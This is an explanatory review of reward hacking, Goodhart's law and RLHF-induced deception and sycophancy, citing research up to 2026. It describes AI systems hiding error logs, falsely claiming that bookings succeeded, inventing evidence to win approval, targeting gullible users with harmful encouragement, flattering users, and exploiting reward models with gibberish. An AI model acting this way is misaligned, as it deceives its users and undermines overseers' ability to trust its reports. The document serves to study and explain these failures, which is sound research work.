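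Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and selection can then give very bad results.

Keep quality as before, but let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The variance of this error is 0.75, which is smaller than in the last example, and the correlation between proxy and quality is a respectable 0.76. An average answer scores 1.5 and has a quality of 0. If the developer keeps only answers above a certain score, the results are roughly as follows:

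| Score must exceed | Share of answers kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

A quality of 10 practically never occurs, while an error of 10 occurs once in a thousand answers. Almost every answer that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error, and its quality is close to average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, if the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal returns to its value before selection as the selection threshold on the proxy rises. They also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, selecting harder raises the average goal without limit.

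Developers usually try to limit the damage by keeping the trained policy close to the original one. They measure the distance by KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the new policy produces output x and Q(x) is the old probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy produces outputs that used to be rare. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for divergence.

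Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the error has a heavy tail. In the example above, an error larger than 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. If a policy produced such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by more than 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produced errors larger than a million once in 100,000 answers, its average score would still rise by more than 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Average quality would hardly change in either case.

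Real reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small models and found that the scores mostly looked like a bell curve. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have gained about 0.03 points at a divergence of 13, a tiny gain for so much divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they are only indirect evidence about the errors, because the tests measured scores. Kwa and colleagues also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

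If error and quality are independent, choosing high scores can't make the average answer worse than choosing at random would, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold. Choosing high scores lowers average quality only if the large errors occur mainly on bad answers. Fabricated evidence can cause such errors, since it can raise an answer's score while lowering its quality.

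*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The paper constructs a case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Increasing the proxy then drives the goal down without limit.

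They also offer a rule of thumb for errors that follow a power law, as in the table. Selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is 14%. In some cases this threshold is much higher than it needs to be. It is 87% for the answers in the table, although their quality kept rising until the selected share shrank to about the top tenth.

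### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse and colleagues avoided assumptions about errors altogether. They asked whether there is any way to improve a policy according to the proxy that makes it worse according to the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

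J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the functions are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, there is no such conflict, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

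If the robot can act at random, the pair of reward functions becomes hackable, because the two again rank some policies in opposite orders. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward function. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same reward. The result still holds if the set is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or to those that act almost without randomness, because both sets contain small continuous ranges of policies, and any such range is enough for the proof.

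Safe and useful proxies exist for finite sets of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original proof had missed. The paper also extends the main theorem to systems that plan using a learned model of their environment. Unless such a model ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally, it will rank some pair in the wrong order.

The theorem establishes what is possible, but not how often it happens. In the cleaning robot example, if training actually maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom, the robot cleans both rooms and the owner gets at least 2 points out of 3. The pair counts as hackable only because the definition compares two policies that training has no reason to produce. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason, and write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

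### A definition based on ordinary behaviour

A developer usually picks a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour she has already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

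In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on total commuting time. With typical driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, but a policy trained on speed alone blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

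true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8, or about 0.38. If the policy had to move as far as χ² = 9 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.38 and would guarantee nothing. The bound suggests maximising

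proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty.

This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes about 7 to the average in KL divergence and about 1,000 in χ², so χ² discourages extreme changes much more. The penalty also covers the situations a policy gets into, not just its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses look like a minor change at each step, but over time they can produce dangerous glucose levels.

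Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on several tasks, including a chatbot task. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for the traffic and glucose tasks. Higher values are better, so −1 is better than −2.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
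| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training on the proxy alone did badly everywhere. The χ² penalty made a large difference to glucose control but a small one to the chatbot, whose task ends after one response, so only its choice of output matters. These figures overstate how well both methods would work in practice, because each uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, and doesn't know r either.

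### Reward models and the gold-model design

Language models have drawn most of the recent attention to this subject because developers train them on proxies that are themselves neural networks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

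Measuring exactly how the goal changes during optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters (weights) and chose between two answers at a time. They used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against those. The smaller model's score was the proxy and the gold model's score stood in for the goal, so they could measure both at every stage.

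They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

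best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The a term gives the initial gain, and the b term makes the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to extremal failure, which happens when answers move outside the range on which the reward model was trained. The b term can't come from independent, normally distributed errors, because those never make the goal fall.

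Calculus gives the peaks. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, where the gain is b·d. With made-up coefficients:

| Method | a | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Peak gain | Gain is back to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | d = 5 |
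| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | d = 12.2 |

In this example, best-of-n works best when choosing from about 1,400 answers. Halving b to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. For reinforcement learning, halving b to 0.2 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to about 55. Small errors in estimating b can therefore cause large errors in predicting when to stop.

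Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

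Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. But these results come from older GPT-3 models, and they used another reward model, the "gold" model, as the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a similar design for their chatbot task, didn't train a policy directly on their gold model because enough optimisation could hack that too. The design also leaves out the errors that matter most for deception, which are those people make when judging answers that only look right.

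### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is smaller than log M, the policy could safely move further. If it is larger, the extra movement brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

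Aouad and colleagues varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak closely followed √(log M), so it rises very slowly with more data. Increasing M 500-fold raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling M again would raise it by about 0.1. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but for the two larger ones statistical tests favoured the square root when the labels were free of noise. They also tried reweighting the answers mathematically, with similar results, but didn't train a policy.

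*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies on creative writing. Its reward models were language models that read two stories and chose the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes for Reddit stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of story pairs outside its training data.

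The judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Accuracy also failed to predict which version of the same judge would train the better policy. A version that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later one that was right 82.3% of the time. A fixed test measures a judge on stories that people wrote, while the policy soon writes stories of a different kind.

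Gold ratings, here Elo ratings that summarise wins and losses as in chess, again peaked and then fell. By the end of training, policies were an average of 60 points below their peak with judges that gave only a verdict, and 130 points below with judges that reasoned. With the reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and one half its size after about 320. But stronger optimisation wasn't always harmful. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for leaving the original policy, the gold rating mostly rose, and the weakest penalty they tried gave the best result.

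The advantage of verdict-only judges may be partly an artefact, because the gold model also gave only verdicts and came from the same family. A different judge preferred the verdict-only group's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. It is safer to conclude that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, which earlier studies also found.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found also occurs with newer models, though where the peak occurs depends heavily on the judge and the training method. Nobody has shown that their exact curves apply to newer models.

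### What the training exploits

Answer length is the best-known example. Gao and colleagues saw trained models give very long answers even where a short one would have been better. A reward model can learn a preference for long answers from good data, and training then pushes length beyond the range where it indicated quality. Tinbergen's oystercatchers made a similar mistake when they chose a giant egg over their own.

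Optimisation can also narrow a model's style. In one of the settings that Raychev and colleagues tested, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of training began with the same line. The judge compared two stories written for the same prompt, so it couldn't detect that the policy used the line nearly everywhere, and the line may be a good opening for any one story. In April 2026 OpenAI described a similar quirk, in which a reward for a "Nerdy" persona had favoured words for creatures. Such a word is harmless in a single answer, and a reward that scores answers separately doesn't penalise repetition across them.

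In the most extreme exploits, even the individual answers have no merit. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. One of the reward models they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave reference answers from GPT-5 an average score of 17.5, and gave gibberish from the more successful of two attacks an average of 43.8. All 800 of that attack's outputs scored above the reference answer to the same question.

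Random strings of text scored −3.4 on average, but a search could find particular kinds of nonsense that the reward model scored highly. These high scores resemble the hidden preferences in Enquist and Arak's models.

These scores don't contradict the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, which describe how often extreme scores turn up under the original policy. An ordinary language model would almost never write this gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty and altered the text before scoring it, to take the search outside natural language. Ordinary training is far more likely to end in long answers and stock phrases. Still, the result shows how large the scoring errors can be if something pushes a policy far enough.

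### The proxy compression hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single explanation for all this, the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many qualities in an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but an evaluator compresses them into one score. Some very different outputs therefore get the same score. For instance, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, optimisation will favour it.

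The hypothesis names three forces. Compression creates the blind spots, optimisation pushes the policy into them, and the policy and evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that often preserve the blind spots. Wang and colleagues sort the resulting exploits into four levels:

- Surface features, such as length, flattery and formatting.
- Shortcuts in how the policy reaches an answer, such as invented reasoning that leads to a correct result.
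- Weaknesses of the evaluator, such as errors that a particular judge tends to miss.
- The environment, such as rewriting the tests or tampering with logs.

This scheme is useful for organising cases as different as a chatbot's padding and a coding agent's edited tests, and its levels can help locate a fault. It also explains why an automatic test can be perfectly accurate about the final answer and still reward invented reasoning.

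As a theory, the hypothesis predicts much less. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as the inevitable consequence of optimisation under information bottlenecks, but compression alone doesn't imply harm. The cleaning robot's proxy ignores the kitchen completely, but maximising it still gives the owner at least two clean rooms. When the error is normally distributed and independent of the goal, maximising the proxy always helps. Whether the goal falls depends on the tails of the error distribution, how the error relates to the goal and how far the policy moves, and the hypothesis doesn't quantify any of these.

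Mutual adaptation is hard to test because it could help or hurt. Wang and colleagues expect it to stabilise blind spots, but Gao and colleagues calculate, under some simplifying assumptions, that regularly training a new reward model on fresh data would raise the final gold score. Both can happen, so the hypothesis would need to specify when each does.

Wang and colleagues expect exploits to escalate through these levels, from surface features to the environment, as policies become more capable. GenProg fits this prediction poorly, because one of its evolved programs deleted the files that held the correct answers even though GenProg had no understanding of its task. What a system can tamper with depends on its access as well as its ability, so a fair test would give weaker and stronger models the same access and the same evaluator, and compare the exploits each one finds.

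## Human approval as a reward for deception (from 2017)

Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that a reward model scored highly but no person would have approved of. Human judgement also has weaknesses that training can exploit. An early example comes from the research that made human approval a practical reward for complicated tasks.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a reward function. They used RLHF, with people choosing between short video clips of an agent instead of written answers. These choices covered less than 1% of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing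 a reward function by hand, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

Another simulated robot had to grasp a ball. It learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and approved. To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

An evaluator who had noticed the gap would not have rewarded the robot, so this is functional deception. Presumably some early clips happened to look like a grasp, evaluators preferred them, and training made similar movements more common.

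### Judging from part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what happened. The usual theory assumes that they see everything. If two sequences of events are worth G and G′ to a person, she prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G − G′))),

where β measures how consistently she picks the better one. Given enough comparisons, these probabilities reveal the difference in value between any two sequences, which is all that training needs to find the best policy.

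Lang and colleagues change one assumption, so that the person sees only an observation, such as a log file or a camera image. She forms a belief about what probably happened and judges by the average value under that belief. RLHF then trains the policy to make things look good to her.

Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 60% of the time. The correct score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With normal logging, the log either confirms success or shows an error, so the evaluator always gives the right score and the agent averages 0.6. But the agent can discard the log. The evaluator believes a blank log means success with probability 0.9, perhaps because many programs print nothing when they work, so she scores every blank log at 0.9. Discarding the log therefore raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, though the installation still fails 40% of the time.

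Two averages describe her mistakes. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which she overrates what happened, counting zero whenever she doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for underrating. With normal logging both are zero. With blank logs she overrates the failures by 0.9, which gives E⁺ = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and underrates the successes by 0.1, which gives E⁻ = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The difference is 0.3, exactly the gap between the apparent and the real value. This holds for any policy:

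J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where J is the policy's true average value and J_obs is its average value in the evaluator's eyes.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, but so is J.

Discarding the log is deceptive inflation relative to normal logging. Overjustification happens when the evaluator is too sceptical. Suppose a different installation always works and prints nothing. This is worth 1 to the user, but the evaluator thinks a blank log means success only half the time. The agent can instead print a long report that proves the installation worked, but the user has to wade through it, so the result is worth only 0.8. The evaluator gives the report 0.8 and the blank log 0.5, so RLHF teaches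 the agent to write reports that the user would rather not have. In a blog post about *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang compares this to a child who is supposed to vacuum the house and follows the parents around, cleaning whichever room they are in.

The main theorem applies when the policy that RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the one RLHF selects. The selected policy must then show at least one of the two faults relative to the best one. Moving from the best policy to the selected one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so E⁺ must rise (deceptive inflation), E⁻ must fall (overjustification), or both.

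The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and it does not establish how serious the fault will be. Lang and colleagues also simulated an installation task with a penalty for hiding errors. As they made the evaluator more suspicious of blank logs, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

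### An evaluator who knows what a blank log means

In the first example, the agent gains by discarding logs only if the evaluator thinks more than 60% of blank logs follow a success. If the agent discards every log, 60% of blank logs follow a success. An evaluator who learns this will score each blank log at 0.6, so the agent will no longer gain by discarding logs.

The agent could do better by hiding only its errors. The original evaluator would then give it an average score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and even one who had learned to score blank logs at 0.6 would give it 0.84. But a blank log would then always mean failure, and once the evaluator learned that, she would score it at 0 and the average would fall back to 0.6. So the evaluator has to keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour, as animal receivers do with their signallers.

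Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows exactly which policy she is judging, and reasons perfectly, will give it the right average score, but they call this case unrealistic. In RLHF, the reward model will also keep scoring blank logs at 0.9 until someone collects new judgements. In this example, even an up-to-date evaluator would remove the gain from hiding without penalising it. Hiding and honest logging would both average 0.6, so training would not push a policy that already hides to stop.

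### Wrong answers that people approve

When answers are either right or wrong, the overestimation error is the share of answers that an evaluator wrongly approves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a very similar quantity with human evaluators.

One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which option was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. The other task was to write a program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

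The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The other was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. RLHF barely improved correctness, but the evaluators approved a larger share of the outputs after it. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

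| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. It still invented evidence, but more believably, and in one case evaluators trusted statistics it had made up. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test the evaluator wrote and were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against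 540), so they hadn't become careless.

### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. In the question task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

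Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance (50%). When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy again stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

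*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that cutting long texts is common in this kind of training. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as ordinary practice.

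As the critics say, the experiment can't show what ordinary RLHF does, but people did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the experiment's flaws help explain why. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could only reward convincing arguments. Once the policy and the reward model both had the passage, correct answers raised the reward too, and the policy learned to give them.

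### Training on ratings from users

Paying people to evaluate a chatbot's answers is expensive, but its users rate them for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens if a company trains a model on those ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

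Language models played the users, and another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. These fell into four environments:

| Environment | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A ticket, which the booking tool fails to buy | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to steer the user away from it |
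| Action advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | An answer, with a hint of the user's own opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the action-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

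The booking environment closely resembles the example of the blank log. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted the error and a good one if it claimed success, since they would discover the truth only after rating the conversation. The model learned to lie about the booking. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details, and sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

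### Targeting the exploitable 2%

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is realistic for bookings, because no user can see the error, but most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Users whose background suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest, who were independent, rewarded good advice.

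Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving well with everyone else. It might recommend the drug to a gullible user but advise an otherwise identical, more independent user against it. The model also targeted gullible users when the background didn't describe them as gullible, so it could identify them from other clues.

A model gets the highest average score by targeting its replies. Suppose each user gives 1 to the kind of reply they like and 0 to the other. Good advice for everyone then averages 0.98, and harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.02. To average 1, the model has to give each group the kind it likes.

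Harm this selective is hard to notice. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a gullible user. Williams and colleagues found that the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues also asked a version of the model trained with 10% gullible users to write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often included a plan to manipulate the user for their own benefit. This looks like evidence of intent, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer. They draw no firm conclusion from it.

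### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would make a harmful model look safer.

The other safeguard used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and remove it from the training data if the assistant's behaviour seemed harmful. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every environment. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example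 by mentioning the weather in New York.

Ofria's test likewise favoured the fast replicators it couldn't detect. In therapy talk and political questions, the model also became consistently harmful even though the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, apparently because the model learned from borderline ones that the filter let through.

### How much simulated users can show

No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing such models to real users would be very expensive and might be unethical, given the advice the models learned to give.

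The main defence of using these simulated users is the 2% result. They don't have to be typical, because training can find a small minority who reward harmful replies. There are several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like to hear their views confirmed, and many rate an answer before its consequences appear. Users often can't see what the software has done, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

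These experiments are good evidence that the incentive exists, but they don't show how easily a real company's training would lead a model to act on it. The simulated users rated conversations much more predictably than real people would, and a real company would combine user ratings with other rewards. The action-advice environment is weaker evidence than the rest because it assumes that users who take the harmful action have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

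They also cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence from real people. That support is weaker now. Micah Carroll, a lead author of the user-feedback paper, helped write the critique. Carroll and his co-authors still think training on user ratings rewards manipulation, and they distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid evaluators. A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

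### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

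The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, including some to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

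OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead.

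The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. Flattery that earns good ratings in training will earn them in the trial too. The expert testers were judging something else, so they could notice a fault that the ratings did not reveal.

This case supports the warning about user ratings better than any simulation, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report the effect of removing only the ratings. It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was deceptive. A user who wants sympathy and gets it doesn't necessarily come to believe anything false, but a user who is praised for a bad business plan would probably not have rewarded the praise if she had known how bad the plan was.

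### Sycophancy in 2026

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count a response as sycophantic only if it goes along with a claim that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into agreeing. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because the messages were chosen to tempt the models, these rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. The range does show that the higher rates are avoidable.

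Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models adapted to what they knew about the user, as in the targeting of gullible users, but this behaviour is much milder and nobody trained these models to exploit the profiles.

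The same researchers looked for the source of the problem in three sets of human judgements and found that people preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the other. The margin was 10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in a dataset that sampled people from five countries. Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with true claims, which is harmless. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So whether human approval rewards flattery depends a lot on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

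Automatic judges can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that avoided correcting the user "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training, small models graded for these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for models graded for the opposite qualities. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities, whereas the direction varied among 20 qualities chosen at random.

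*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions whether training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. A typical model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and only then trains on people's preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage, which gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the score after the imitation stage was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points.

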